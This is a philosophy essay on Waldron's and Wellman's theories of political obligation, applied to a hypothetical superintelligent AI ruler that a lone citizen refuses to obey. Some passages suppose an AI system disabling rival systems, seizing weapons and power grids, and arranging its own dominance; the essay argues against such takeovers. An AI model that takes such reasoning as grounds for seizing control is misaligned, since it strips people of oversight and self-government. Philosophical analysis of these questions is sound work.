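Waldron's own explanation starts with a father, Hobbes, who has one cake and decides to give each of his five children an equal slice. Calvin, a neighbor's child watching over the fence, says that "to each an equal amount of cake" entitles him to a slice too. Hobbes answers that he meant each of his own children. This might be unfair to Calvin, but Hobbes's principle can still be just if Calvin's parents have already served cake on their side of the fence, or if the whole neighborhood follows a rule that parents serve their own children.

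Waldron calls such principles range-limited because they settle claims only among a specified set of people. A person is an insider if the principle is partly meant to deal with her claims along with the others', and everyone else is an outsider. Institutions have insiders and outsiders in the same sense. New Zealand's welfare system exists partly to do justice to the claims of people who live in New Zealand, so residents are insiders and most French people are outsiders.

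Countries are harder to justify than garden fences. Waldron notes that the poorest New Zealanders are far better off than most people in Bangladesh, which makes it uncomfortable to argue about justice among New Zealanders as though Bangladeshis did not exist. He takes his justification for starting with a limited group from Immanuel Kant, who argues that people who want to use the same land and water will disagree about who may have what. Even if they are all good-natured, each will do what seems right to him, and none can feel safe from violence until they share laws and courts. Kant concludes that people who live "unavoidably side by side" have a duty to enter a civil order together, and that each may compel the others to join. Nobody can wait until every possible conflict has arisen, so people should begin with their neighbors, whose plans are most likely to clash with their own. The arrangement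 is provisional, and its scope has to grow as people's dealings spread.

Waldron (2011) later made this a general theory of political community in *The Principle of Proximity*. He argues that people should form states with the neighbors they would otherwise be likely to fight, rather than seek out people who share their language or religion. Conflicts between neighbors are frequent and complicated, and managing them takes the dense body of law that a state provides. Law can in principle regulate conflicts between distant people too.

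The refuser's comparison with Finland now looks weak. Finnish courts have nothing to do with the Peruvian farmer's quarrels, but the ruler settles the refuser's claims against the people around her, so she is an insider whether or not she has accepted anything. *Obey the Just States?*, a set of Pomona College course notes, offers Simmons a reply. States themselves limited principles such as "one person, one vote" to their citizens, and they then claim the job of administering the principles they have made, much as the Institute did.

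Waldron can answer this for many conflicts but perhaps not for all. Two families who draw from the same river have competing claims before anyone founds a court. But if a ruler listed the refuser in a register of "contributors" and announced that it would do justice among them, it would have invented the relationship it proposed to regulate. The refuser could throw away the ruler's letter, as Simmons did with his.

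### What an institution must ask of people

Waldron illustrates what insiders and outsiders owe with an institution that divides a fund equally between two people, A and B. It needs people to follow three principles:

- **P1:** Take only your just share. In this example, neither A nor B may take more than half.
- **P2:** Accept the institution's supervision in applying P1. If A and B disagree about what counts as half, they can tell a passing stranger to mind her own business, but they must accept the decision of the official whose job is to settle it.
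- **P3:** Do not undermine the institution's administration of P1.

P1 and P2 bind only insiders. P3 binds everyone whose actions could affect the institution's work, including A and B. Suppose a mischievous outsider, C, upsets the division between A and B but takes nothing for herself. She has not violated P1, since she has no share to exceed. Waldron thinks she acts wrongly because A or B ends up with less than his due.

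P3 required the French officials in the *Rainbow Warrior* affair not to interfere with New Zealand's courts, while P2 also requires residents of Auckland to accept those courts' decisions. Waldron therefore answers Dworkin that a New Zealander owes New Zealand's institutions a different kind of duty from the one she owes France's, regardless of where she has more opportunities to help. He admits that this doesn't fully explain patriotism. After years in the United States, he still felt a fierce loyalty to New Zealand and its sports teams that had nothing to do with principles of justice.

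P3 has an exception. If a Bangladeshi interferes with New Zealand's institutions to replace them with a fair global system, there may be no moral basis for condemning him. Under the narrower principle, New Zealanders have claims of justice against each other, but they cannot hold those claims against people whose interests the principle ignores. The exception does not cover the French, who already live under just institutions of their own.

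P2 matters most to the refuser. P1 would forbid her to take other people's shares even if nobody administered them, and P3 requires no more of her than of foreigners. Under P2, the fact that an institution has reached a decision matters, so P2 comes closest to a duty to obey. But it is narrower than that duty usually is, because it requires her to accept supervision of P1, not to do everything she is told.

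### Just, effective and singled out

Many organizations might offer to administer P1. An insurgent movement can appoint "officials" and declare that its laws apply to the whole country. Waldron therefore sets conditions that an organization must meet before insiders have to accept its supervision.

The institution has to be just, and Waldron considers only fully just institutions, leaving what people owe to imperfect ones for later work. He concedes that this makes the discussion artificial. His argument, as it stands, therefore does not establish what the refuser owes to a ruler that is only somewhat more just than the alternatives.

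He answers Simmons by distinguishing two ways an institution can be just. It may operate justly, raising and spending its money fairly, and it may also do something that justice requires. The Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers is just only in the first way. A philosopher can admit that it is fairly run and that helping philosophers is nice, but deny that justice requires him to give them special help beyond the welfare schemes he already pays for.

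Waldron then supposes that the people in Montana set up an institute for the homeless instead. They are right that homeless people are entitled to much more than they receive, the institute is effective, and no other organization is dealing with the problem. Waldron suggests that as soon as we learned all this, we might have a duty to send a check for whatever amount the institute determined. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but wonders whether the discomfort is mostly due to our bad faith about justice.

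Most people would probably agree that they owe the homeless something in this case. It is less obvious that they owe the amount the institute sets, since someone could perhaps work out her own share and give it directly to a person sleeping in her street. Waldron would reply that justice requires cooperation. A single donation seems to do little to relieve world poverty, and what it makes sense for each person to give depends on what others are doing. If the institute has set everyone's contribution so that the total is enough, a donor who picks her own figure may leave it short.

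A superintelligent ruler might do both kinds of work, running a famine reserve and a program to make every adult fluent in four languages, both with perfect fairness. A refuser who withholds her contribution to the language program can raise the philosopher's objection to the Institute, but she cannot raise it against the famine reserve.

An organization must also be effective, since nobody has a natural duty to support a lost cause, such as a government in exile or a hopeless insurgency, however good its plans. Waldron makes each person's duty depend on whether enough other people are disposed to comply. This avoids the apparent circularity of requiring people to comply only if an institution is effective, when it is effective only if they comply. With nine in ten people on its side, the ruler easily meets Waldron's condition.

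Finally, there has to be a reason to recognize this organization and not a rival. Waldron mentions parts of Northern Ireland where the IRA punished muggers, collected money and distributed welfare in competition with the British state. He doesn't claim that either side was just, but even two just rivals could make incompatible demands. One might tell motorists to drive on the left and the other on the right. One might help the poor through the tax system and the other through welfare payments, and carrying out half of each scheme might be unfair even though either would be fair as a whole. Their supporters might also fight, and organized groups fight more destructively than individuals. So people in one territory need one system and some way to single it out.

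### Nomination by the majority

Majority support can determine which institution people should follow, even if they never promised to follow it. Suppose forty families share a reservoir during a drought. They need someone to record how much water each family takes, and two neighbors, Ana and Ben, offer. Most families choose Ana. A family that preferred Ben has promised nothing, but its members already had a duty to take only their fair share, and they should now go by Ana's record. If they went by Ben's, the two records would disagree and the reservoir might run dry.

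Waldron compares this kind of consent to a nomination. Unlike a promise, it affects people who were never asked. The French, for example, need to know which institutions New Zealanders support before they can know which ones to leave alone. Also unlike a promise, it does not always have to be expressed. Even without a vote, a system is the obvious choice if almost everybody knows that most people would choose it over its rival.

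The founding vote can therefore help to bind the refuser without her consent, by singling out the ruler as the institution to carry out duties she already had. The vote would not help if she had no such duties, or if a different ruler were the only just one.

Dominance alone can also single out an institution. When a state is unchallenged in its territory, everyone can see that it is the one to cooperate with, if they should cooperate with any. Waldron thinks dominance is enough in most cases, whether or not the state is popular.

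### A ruler that makes itself unchallengeable

Dominance is a more troubling criterion when the ruler can arrange it. Suppose that a superintelligent system, without holding a vote, disables every rival system overnight and takes control of the world's weapons and power grids. It hurts nobody, and in the morning it begins to govern well. Waldron's test seems to single it out that same morning, because it is effective and no rival remains.

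Suppose a man secretly locks all but one of a theater's exits, and a fire breaks out. Everyone should leave by the exit that still works, and it would be foolish to fight over the others. But the man can't defend what he did by pointing out that everyone uses his door, and he ought to unlock the rest as soon as it is safe. Similarly, the ruler's dominance may give people a reason to cooperate with the ruler for now, but it does not entitle the ruler to stay dominant.

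Waldron would also say that such a ruler is probably unjust, since he observes that most of us think only democratic institutions are just. Requiring that an institution be singled out protects much less against a takeover than requiring that it be just. Waldron turns to popular support when there are rival contenders, so a ruler that prevents rivals from forming would never face that comparison. If nine in ten people voted for the ruler but nine in ten of their grandchildren wanted to be rid of it, it would still be the dominant institution.

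Some philosophers who share Waldron's Kantian starting point require more than this. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, reports that Anna Stilz now derives a state's claim to rule partly from the willing affirmation of a wide majority of its participants. That condition would disqualify a ruler whose subjects had turned against it, but it would not help a lone refuser, since a wide majority can affirm the ruler without her. Miller worries that such theories move back toward making the state's authority depend on what people choose.

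### Replacing governments that were already just

Suppose that the ruler did win the worldwide vote, but that New Zealand already had a just and effective government, which most New Zealanders supported. The ruler and its builders were outsiders to that government, and P3 required them not to undermine it. New Zealand has about five million people, and all of them could have voted no without noticeably reducing a worldwide majority. Whether the vote releases the ruler and its builders from this duty depends on whether the right territory for measuring majority support is New Zealand or the world, which the vote itself cannot settle.

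According to Miller, Kant's argument doesn't settle it either. It would work in a world of small, widely separated islands, where people could not avoid their fellow islanders and rarely met anyone else. In the actual world, populations run into each other, and when they don't, it is often because somebody drew a border between them. The argument also doesn't clearly rule out a world state, since people will have some dealings across any border. Kant himself opposed a world state because he feared a universal despotism that would end in "the graveyard of freedom".

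Miller argues that if what matters is that somebody provides just laws, it is hard to see what is wrong with annexing a just country and governing it equally well. He quotes Waldron's answer that this would solve the problem but "not in a respectful way", because the people who have the disputes may have their own perspective on how to resolve them. Stilz argues that a forced merger with the United States would disrespect the work Canadians have done together over many years to shape their own laws. Miller replies that, without assuming a common culture, Waldron cannot explain why it is more respectful to let a local majority dominate a local minority than to let an outsider rule both. His objection has some force, but a New Zealander on the losing side of a national election has at least helped to run the system that produced the result. She would lose that role if people elsewhere abolished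 the country's institutions.

The best justification for replacing a just national government is the one Waldron offers the Bangladeshi. National institutions may have neglected people with strong claims, and only a wider institution may be able to hear them. Kant's requirement that legal orders grow as people's dealings spread supports the same conclusion. This could justify a ruler taking over the allocation of carbon emissions or ocean fishing, but not the criminal courts in Auckland, which neglected nobody abroad. A ruler that took over those courts because it could run them slightly better would be like a neighbor recutting a cake that Hobbes has already divided fairly.

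Once the takeover has succeeded, though, New Zealanders no longer have a duty to support their old government, because it has become a lost cause. The ruler is now the only institution available, and if it is just, they may have to accept its supervision, even though it should never have displaced the old government. A refuser could reasonably find this outrageous, but most states have conquest or usurpation in their past, and if that permanently canceled the duty to support them, hardly anyone would have it today. She would have a better complaint if the ruler could safely return the courts to New Zealanders who want them back but refused to. That would be a present injustice, and Waldron's argument covers only just institutions.

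### The four refusers

The complying refuser takes only her share, obstructs nobody and does what the ruler decides. She satisfies P1 and P3, and in her conduct she also satisfies P2. Waldron would say she is mistaken only about her reasons. The mistake would matter if the ruler refused her permission to build a barn on land she was sure was hers. If P2 binds her, she should appeal and accept the result. If she must judge each case only on its merits, she has no moral reason to wait for permission when she is confident that she is right and that the barn will harm nobody. As a complying refuser, she will wait anyway, but she will see this as keeping out of trouble.

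The withholding refuser breaches P1 if she keeps money that other people are entitled to as a matter of justice. She breaches P2 if she pays what she thinks is right instead of what the ruler has determined. Work is harder to fit into this scheme, because dividing a fund between A and B does not show whether B has a claim to A's labor. Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, objects that Waldron leaves it unclear what supporting an institution includes, and that his examples establish only a duty not to obstruct. They do not show whether supporting a just state means paying taxes, serving in its army or praising it.

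None of the three principles covers the order to take a medicine that benefits only the withdrawing refuser. P1 settles claims between people, and nobody else has a claim to her good health. P2 covers only the administration of P1. The third principle does not apply either, because not taking the medicine does not undermine anyone's share of anything.

Tunick gives a similar case, in which a New Zealander visits Georgia when the state punishes consensual gay sex. Georgia's institutions protect people from the kind of conflict Kant feared, so if there is a natural duty to obey every law of a reasonably just state, the visitor must obey this one. Tunick finds that disturbing and suggests limiting the duty to laws whose violation would tend to promote violence and disorder. P2, as Waldron words it, does not require obedience to every law, so he does not need to reply that a state with such a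 law is not fully just, though he could.

A ruler might try to extend P2 by telling the withdrawing refuser that her medicine affects other people's shares, because she will need a scarce hospital bed if she gets ill. Sometimes this would be true. But almost any private choice affects somebody's share of something, and if the ruler were the final judge of what falls under P1, P2 would become a duty to obey the ruler about everything. P2 has a limited scope only if she can sometimes say, correctly, that an order has nothing to do with P1.

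The obstructing refuser breaches P3 when she cuts the ruler's cables or bribes its inspectors, whether or not she is an insider. It is less clear what else counts as undermining. Waldron includes economic pressure among the ways France undermined New Zealand's justice system. By that measure, a refuser who organized a strike against the ruler might also be in breach, which would leave her very few ways to oppose it. But the French were trying to free two people whom a fair court had convicted. A strike to win a vote on replacing the ruler need not stop anybody from getting a just share, and a campaign before a scheduled vote uses a procedure that is part of the just order.

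### Harm and fairness

Perhaps the obstructing refuser acts wrongly simply because she harms others. Tunick asks us to suppose that the playboy's bribe frees a drug kingpin who sells poisoned drugs, and that informers and users will die as a result. We can condemn the bribe because it leads to their deaths, without asking whether the court was part of a just state. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) similarly argues that Waldron conflates the natural duty of justice with the duty not to harm. If he does, a refuser who cuts the power to a hospital still acts wrongly, but the complying refuser can say that she harms nobody and owes the ruler nothing more.

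P3 is open to this objection because Waldron defends it entirely by its consequences. Tunick points out that some bribes have trivial consequences. Waldron could reply that a rule against bribing judges has good results overall, but he would then face the familiar objections to judging acts by generally useful rules, including the question of why anyone should follow the rule when breaking it would do no damage.

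The objection is weaker against P1. A corrupt judge who gives B's field to A harms B only if the field was rightfully B's, so we have to know what justice entitles people to before we can identify the harm. P2 is different because a person can defy an official decision without harming anyone. If she still has a duty to accept the decision, something other than harm must explain it.

*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* also argues that Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless he adds a theory of fairness. An institution has dealings with me because it settles my claims, but that may not explain why I owe it more than a distant stranger does. Fairness could explain this, since I benefit when other people limit their claims after the institution decides against them. But fair play usually creates obligations only for people who have willingly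 accepted benefits, so relying on it would give the refuser a new way to escape the obligation.

Waldron can also explain P2 with Kant's argument. Someone who fences a field requires everyone else to stay out of it, and she can hardly demand that of them while insisting that she alone may judge whether the demand is just. This argument is close to the one from fairness, but it depends on what she claims from others, whether or not she has accepted anything from them, so she could escape it only by claiming nothing.

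Even then, P2 cannot settle whether the ruler is just. Tunick notes that French officials might have thought Greenpeace was violating France's right to test its weapons, and that prosecuting the agents was therefore unjust. We cannot use the natural duty to decide who was right. Tunick thinks it is easier to find out whether somebody consented, or whether a scheme shares its burdens fairly, than whether a state is just. A refuser who disputes the ruler's justice cannot be told to accept the ruler's verdict on that question, because she has a duty to accept its verdicts only if it is just.

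### A world without outsiders

Today everyone is an outsider to most institutions. Nobody on earth would be an outsider to a worldwide ruler with a general mandate, because part of its purpose would be to settle everyone's claims. Calvin could not live outside its jurisdiction.

Worldwide scope would remove much of the special allegiance objection, since nobody could ask why a refuser should support this ruler and not some equally just government elsewhere. Simmons allows that a general duty of justice might bind people to only one state if it were the only just one, but he objects that we do not normally think political obligations depend on such accidents. Waldron's account is less vulnerable to this objection because an insider's duty comes from the claims the institution settles, and so would survive the founding of a second just state on Mars. Wellman's theory of rescue faces its own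 version of the particularity problem. Worldwide scope also removes the Bangladeshi's excuse for interfering. No living person would be left out, although a ruler might still neglect people who have not been born.

Kant's argument may not support a ruler of this scope. According to *Putting proximity in its place* (2020), political, economic and technological developments mean that we now seem to live side by side with virtually everyone. If unavoidable contact creates a duty to share a legal order, everyone might have to share one with everyone else. But the article argues that proximity comes in degrees and so cannot determine how to divide the world into peoples or territories. That does not require us to abolish the divisions either. A woman in Chile has much to settle with the family upstream, but very little with a family in Mongolia beyond the state of the atmosphere and perhaps the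 price of copper. Waldron holds that a state's dense body of law is for dense conflicts. Worldwide contact is therefore a good reason for worldwide rules about the atmosphere, but not about inheritance.

A ruler could also extend its authority by increasing the contact between people. If it moved every farm onto one irrigation system, each farmer's share of the water would depend on the others', and the ruler could then say that they all needed a common supervisor. The shared system may be a good way to grow food, but if the ruler built it only to bring people under its rule, that would be like locking the theater doors in the earlier example.

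People can be insiders for some purposes and outsiders for others. If the ruler had a mandate only to limit emissions, everyone would be an insider to its decisions about emissions and would owe it only noninterference in the rest of its work. Even under a general mandate, the refuser can ask which of her claims against other people any given directive is meant to settle.

The remaining case is the refuser who withdraws to her remote farm. Simmons describes a fur trapper in a desolate province of an otherwise well-organized country. The government cannot afford to send police or soldiers there, so he receives none of its benefits. Simmons thinks the trapper obviously has no duty to follow the country's gun laws or fight in its wars, and he takes this to show that benefits matter to political obligation. Waldron's theory gives a different reason for leaving the trapper alone. If there are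 plenty of furs and nobody else for three hundred miles, no one has a claim that competes with his, so there is no conflict for an institution to settle.

The farmer is rarely so isolated. Other people may want her land. Her well may draw on the same groundwater as a village twenty miles away, and if she burns her fields, the smoke will reach somebody. Unlike breathing, farming requires her to claim land and water, even if she refuses the ruler's services. On Waldron's argument, she is an insider with respect to those claims as long as the ruler is just. She must take no more than her share of the water and let the ruler determine what that share is. It doesn't follow that she must obey orders to take her medicine or attend the ruler's assemblies, because those orders don't settle any competing claims between her and the village.

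Withdrawing reduces the number of things the ruler may decide for her, but not to zero, because she has to live somewhere. If land and water were plentiful, a just ruler could set aside a generous allotment for people like her and leave them alone on it, but she would still have to accept its decision about where the boundary ran.

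## Wellman's argument from rescue to coercion

On Waldron's account, the remote farmer has to accept the ruler's decisions about land and water because other people have competing claims to them. Wellman's argument would apply to her even if nobody wanted her land. He holds that we may sometimes make a person help others who are in danger, whether or not she has any dealings with them. Wellman first used this idea to justify the state in a 1996 article. He developed it in *Toward a Liberal Theory of Political Obligation* (2001) and his book-length debate with Simmons, *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005).

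Wellman's half of the book, *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, begins with a bumper sticker he saw as a child, which read "Taxation is slavery!" It baffled him, because he admired the roads and looked forward to paying taxes. Years later he decided that the comparison was surprisingly hard to answer. A slave owner forces people to work for him, and a state that takes a third of someone's income under threat seems to enslave her for a third of her working life. Benefiting its subjects doesn't justify the state's coercion, since slave owners also feed and house their slaves. Nor does the contentment of most subjects, since slavery would be wrong even if the slaves were happy. Both practices coerce people without their consent, so anyone who defends the state has to explain why it may do so.

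Wellman's explanation has four premises:

1. States supply vitally important benefits.
2. These benefits would be unavailable without states.
3. States can supply them without imposing unreasonable costs on the people they coerce.
4. It is permissible to coerce people when this is necessary to rescue others from serious peril and does not cost the people coerced unreasonably much.

Wellman concludes that states may coerce their subjects, but this does not establish that anyone must obey them. The fourth premise is the part of the samaritan principle that permits force, and another part requires people to help. A refuser who accepted the argument could no longer complain that the ruler wronged her by making her comply.

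The third premise is partly a moral claim, although it looks factual. Renzo (2008) notes in *Duties of Samaritanism and Political Obligation* that it includes the idea that nobody could rightly refuse to bear the burdens. So we cannot test it just by adding up what a government takes from people.

### Life without a state

To support the first two premises, Wellman asks us to imagine that our state has disappeared. Like Kant, he expects even decent people to disagree about what belongs to whom, because it is clear what counts as "the fruits of one's labor" when someone catches a fish in the ocean, but not for most of what people own in a modern economy. A few people would steal, and their victims would spend less time producing things and more time guarding them. Victims would also have to punish offenders themselves. Suppose Jane punishes Jennifer for a crime. Jennifer may be innocent, or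 Jane may punish her too harshly. Even if the punishment is fair, Jennifer and her family may sincerely believe it isn't and retaliate. They will see the retaliation as justice, but Jane's family will see it as a second crime.

Each of these problems makes the others worse, and Wellman concludes that life would be horribly perilous for the vast majority of people. He thinks private protection companies could not prevent this, because some people would not subscribe and each company would take its own clients' side. As Renzo puts Wellman's view, the companies would reproduce their clients' conflicts on a larger scale. Only an organization that can coerce everyone in a territory can give them one set of rules and one impartial judge.

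### Cathy's car and the bus

The fourth premise rests on an example. Amy has a seizure and will die unless Beth takes her to the nearest hospital immediately. The only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who is not around. Renzo, who recounts the example, expects most of us to agree that Beth may take the car because Amy's life is at stake, even though Cathy normally decides what happens to it.

Two changes to the example show why the argument needs both its second and its third premise. If Beth could call a taxi, she would have no right to take Cathy's car, since she could save Amy without it. And if the only way to save Amy were to chop off Cathy's arm, Beth would have to let Amy die, because the harm to Cathy would be too great. Likewise, a state may not coerce people if they could be safe without coercion, or if it could protect them only by placing an unreasonable burden on the people it coerces.

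Beth needs only one car, but a state normally needs contributions from millions of people. Wellman therefore has another example, which Klosko (2003) describes in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*. A group of people can escape danger only by bus, and three of them each own a part of one. A mechanic may take the parts, assemble the bus and drive everyone to safety, and a state may force the owners to hand over the parts. This is closer to taxation because the contributors are also passengers.

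A refuser might reject the fourth premise. She could agree that Cathy ought to lend the car but deny that Beth may take it without asking. Wellman himself says in *Doing One's Fair Share*, the next chapter of his half of the book, that a duty to rescue is less controversial than a right to coerce people for the sake of a rescue. His starting point also makes that right harder to defend. Hessler explains in *Liberal Rights and Responsibilities* that Wellman presumes individuals have "dominion" over their own affairs, meaning that they may do as they wish without interference unless they violate others' rights. Hessler does not object to positive rights to assistance, but finds it unclear how they fit with dominion.

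They are consistent if dominion is only a presumption, as Hessler describes it elsewhere in her review. A refuser who thinks dominion can never be overridden would have to tell Beth to leave the car and watch Amy die, which few people would accept. The premises about necessity and burden are more open to dispute when the ruler is superintelligent.

### Other people's peril

Wellman rejects the simpler argument that the refuser may be coerced because she needs a government too. He gives two reasons. First, the premise may be false, because a "rugged individualist" might prefer to take her chances without a state. Second, even if she would benefit, each of us has a right to choose whether and how other people benefit us. Wellman compares coercing her for her own benefit to an investment company taking over someone's life savings without permission, which wrongs the owner even if it makes her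 rich.

Wellman therefore justifies coercing each person by the danger to others. The state may tax Ana because Ben would otherwise be in peril, and Ben because Ana would be. Both end up safer, but the state doesn't tax either of them for their own good. Renzo sees this as the theory's main attraction. It also explains why the people being rescued need not have accepted anything, since we don't expect Amy to give formal consent before Beth lifts her into the car.

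The argument still assumes that somebody wants to be rescued. Suppose everyone on an island prefers the dangers of life without a government. A ruler that taxed each of them to protect the rest would act paternalistically toward them all, even though it never taxed anyone for her own good. Klosko (2004), in *Duties to Assist Others and Political Obligations*, makes a similar point about people who live in peace on a Polynesian island. If someone told us to help save them, we could reasonably ask, "save them from what?"

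The founding vote matters here, even though it cannot bind the refuser. If nine in ten adults voted for the ruler, billions of potential beneficiaries want its protection, and it can coerce the refuser for their sake without overriding the beneficiaries' wishes. But the vote doesn't show that they are in serious peril, because people also vote for governments to get smaller benefits, such as shorter waits at the dentist.

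Klosko doubts that the state can treat the refuser and her neighbors so differently. It provides them all with the same security, and if her neighbors need it so badly that the state may force her to help supply it, presumably she needs it too. That presumption is fair if she has said nothing, but weaker if she has explained that she would rather do without. Klosko replies that very few people genuinely prefer to live in the woods and that we can deal with them after settling what everyone else must do. But there are roughly six billion adults in the world. If one in ten refuses the ruler, and only one in a thousand of those wants to live beyond any government's protection, that is 600,000 people. An advantage of Wellman's argument is that he need not claim to know their interests better than they do.

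### Peril compared with what?

Replacing "states" with "the ruler" in the four premises gives a parallel argument for superintelligent rule. The first premise seems easily true. A superintelligent ruler could publish detailed property law, catch nearly every thief and judge disputes in which it had no stake. A court provides less benefit if the losing party doesn't regard it as impartial, and Jennifer might distrust a verdict whose reasoning she could not follow. But nine in ten people have chosen this judge, and many of them already distrust their current judges.

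The second premise is much less secure. "Without the ruler" could mean without any government or with the governments that people have now. Wellman compares having a state with having none because he is arguing against anarchists, and he says that by "statism" he means merely the denial of anarchism. The same comparison for the ruler would show only that people need some government, not that they need the ruler's.

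A supporter of the ruler could object that this reasoning also counts against human governments. Norwegians would not fall into chaos without the Norwegian state if Sweden were willing to govern them, so the Norwegian state isn't strictly necessary either. And human governments coerce people too, so they are not much like a taxi, whose driver comes willingly.

The objection is right that a government does not have to be irreplaceable. If two parked cars would do equally well, Beth may take one of them, even though she could save Amy with the other. But human governments are already protecting people, so they resemble a second car that has picked Amy up and is halfway to the hospital. Beth may not then take Cathy's car just because it would give Amy a smoother ride.

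Beth might be allowed to take Cathy's car if the other car were very slow. Suppose Amy has an even chance of surviving her journey, and Cathy's car would raise it to nine in ten. Most of us would probably let Beth take Cathy's car, although Amy might have survived without it. Klosko allows for this when he says that a person may choose her own way of helping unless it is "demonstrably inadequate or at least substantially inferior". So the ruler's case depends on how much serious peril people face under human governments and how much of it only the ruler could remove.

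Wellman describes life without a state as lacking "the security necessary to pursue meaningful projects and relationships". A family may live like that now in a province that nominally belongs to a state but that three militias are fighting over. Someone in New Zealand mostly does not, but she can't dismiss the family's danger as somebody else's business because, as Renzo notes, samaritan duties hold between people generally. If the ruler alone could bring peace to the province, it might be justified in making her contribute, but it would not need to take over the courts in Auckland to do so.

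In one respect a worldwide ruler fits the samaritan principle better than existing states do. Renzo supposes that Cathy's car has room for only one patient, and that a second woman, Diana, is in worse condition than Amy. Beth, a doctor, should take Diana. Italy does the opposite when it spends most of its welfare budget on Italians while people elsewhere are starving. Renzo infers that a duty to rescue cannot explain the state's authority as we normally understand it. A worldwide ruler has no foreigners, so it could help the people in most danger first. But then it would have to spend the New Zealander's taxes on the militia-torn province before her neighbors' less urgent needs.

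### Governments without a government

Wellman's reasons for preferring a state to private protection companies might also support putting a ruler above all states. Governments have no common legislature or police force. They sincerely disagree about borders and fishing grounds, arm themselves because others might attack, and judge their own cases when they punish each other. Wellman's complaint that protection companies take their clients' side applies fairly well to national armies. Jane and Jennifer could be two countries, and if they had nuclear weapons, their feud could kill far more people than any quarrel between families.

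This is a serious argument, but conflict between governments is not as bad for most people as conflict without governments. Wellman says that nearly everyone would find it almost impossible to live a rewarding life without a state. The lack of a world government has not stopped most Canadians from raising children or running businesses, though each year they do face some chance of an enormous war. If no one but the ruler could remove that danger, and treaties or a system limited to verifying them would not be enough, the samaritan principle might permit the ruler to take control of the weapons. Removing the danger would not require it to write unrelated laws, such as Canada's law on divorce.

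### A crop blight

Suppose a fungus is killing wheat, rice and maize on every continent. To stop it, farmers have to burn certain fields on the same day, in a pattern that changes with the wind. Human governments try to organize this with a superintelligent system as their adviser. The advice is good, but three governments argue about it for a week and the fungus spreads further. The world has enough grain for eleven months, after which perhaps two billion people will starve. The system could still contain the fungus if it ordered the burnings itself and enforced its orders.

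The refuser's farm is in the fungus's path. The fungus cannot harm her potatoes, but they can carry it to her neighbors' fields. The system, now acting as ruler, orders her to burn them, and she refuses. All four of Wellman's premises seem to hold. Preventing mass starvation is a vital benefit, and people have already tried to do it without the ruler. She would lose one harvest, which the ruler can replace from its stores, so her loss is closer to lending a car than to losing an arm. The ruler may burn the field without pretending that this is for her own good.

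The failed attempt with an adviser matters because, if the governments had acted in time, the adviser would have served the same purpose as Amy's taxi, and nobody would have needed a ruler. Much of what a superintelligent system could do for people doesn't require it to rule them. It could design a vaccine or predict a flood and give people the results. A supporter who wants it to govern has to show that people would fail to use its help, not merely that its help would be valuable.

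If a taxi driver refused to take Amy, Beth could still use Cathy's car, even though the driver was to blame and Cathy had done nothing wrong. Similarly, three stubborn governments can give the ruler a right to burn an innocent person's field, though this may seem unfair.

This justification ends once the fungus is gone. The chance that Amy will have another seizure doesn't entitle Beth to keep Cathy's car. The ruler could reply that new blights are likely and that restoring its powers each time would take too long. This would sometimes be a good reply, since towns pay for fire brigades between fires, and it might justify a permanent authority over crop diseases. But a general government would need a similar argument for everything else it did.

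### Governing better

Now suppose that New Zealand has a reasonably competent human government, but the ruler could do better. It would cut the wait for a civil trial from fourteen months to three weeks, make houses cheaper and raise average incomes by a fifth. Almost everyone would gain, but the ruler would not be rescuing anyone. It would be as if Beth took Cathy's car to give a healthy Amy a lift to the shops, because Beth drives better than the taxi driver.

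The samaritan principle does not permit the ruler to coerce the refuser for improvements like these. Wellman faces the same problem with existing states. In *Just and Unjust Laws*, the last of his chapters on the question, he grants that samaritanism seems unable to justify functions that rescue nobody from peril. He thinks it can justify more than critics expect, but that many practices of liberal democracies may be entirely unjustified. He adds that other moral considerations might justify further obligations. Perhaps they could, but in New Zealand's case they would have to justify replacing the government in the first place, and rescue would contribute little to the argument.

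Hessler describes a related example that Wellman uses against Waldron. The media owner Ted Turner founds an institute that promotes justice by rewarding virtuous people, and Wellman asks whether it may tax everyone to pay for the rewards. Hessler doubts that rewarding virtue is a matter of political justice. Under the samaritan principle we wouldn't have to settle that, because going without a reward puts nobody in peril.

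People can easily lose sight of this limit. In *A Lenten thought on good Samaritans* (2020), the legal philosopher Leslie Green writes that he has heard someone say Catalans have a "Samaritan duty" to stay in Spain because Catalonia is richer than the rest of it. A unionist told him that Scots have such a duty to stay in the United Kingdom because Scotland is more humane. People who are poorer than the Catalans are not necessarily in danger, and a ruler's supporters could stretch the word "Samaritan" in the same way.

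They could also argue that better government saves lives even in well-run countries. Suppose safer roads under the ruler would prevent 200 deaths a year among New Zealand's five million people. Each person's annual risk of death would fall by only one in 25,000, and nobody could say whom the ruler had saved. Wellman can't ignore the deaths for that reason, since much police work reduces small risks. But if every such reduction counts as a rescue, almost anything that affects how long people live, including their diet, would give the ruler a reason to take over.

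We could require that a danger be bad enough to deprive a person of the security Wellman describes, and a one-in-25,000 risk is not. But dismissing the risk this way seems too quick when 200 people will die. It is better to ask whether saving them requires superintelligent rule. The ruler could give its road designs to the transport ministry, which would presumably be glad to have them. If the ministry ignored them year after year, the case for coercion would become stronger, but only for taking over the roads.

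### When human governments are gone

If the ruler has governed for fifty years and no human government is left, dismissing it tomorrow would put people in the situation Wellman fears. His original comparison with having no state would then be the right one, at least for a while, and the second premise would be true of the ruler.

It would be true even if the ruler had removed the alternatives on purpose, like the man who locked the theater's exits, but the ruler would then have to let people build new governments. *Individual Sovereignty and Political Legitimacy*, a dissertation that develops Wellman's argument, limits the right to rescue to people who are in peril through no fault of their own. Some of those who voted to abolish their governments might not meet that condition, but their children would, as Amy does.

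### Costs and the seat on the bus

Klosko's main objection concerns the third premise. We have a duty to rescue a drowning child even if this ruins our clothes and an expensive pair of shoes, but not if we have to run into a burning building that may collapse. States often demand large sacrifices, taking a substantial part of people's incomes and sometimes ordering them to fight and perhaps die. Klosko argues that a principle limited to rescues that require only small sacrifices cannot justify these demands, and that Wellman's examples make this difficulty hard to see. In the version of the car story he discusses, the rescuer brings the car back with an apologetic note. Our judgment would be less clear if she never returned it. The owners of the bus parts presumably have no use for them, so they lose almost nothing by giving them up.

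A superintelligent ruler might avoid much of this objection. If machines did most of the work, it could protect people while taxing them very little, and it would have little reason to send anyone into battle. An existing state may be unable to demand so little.

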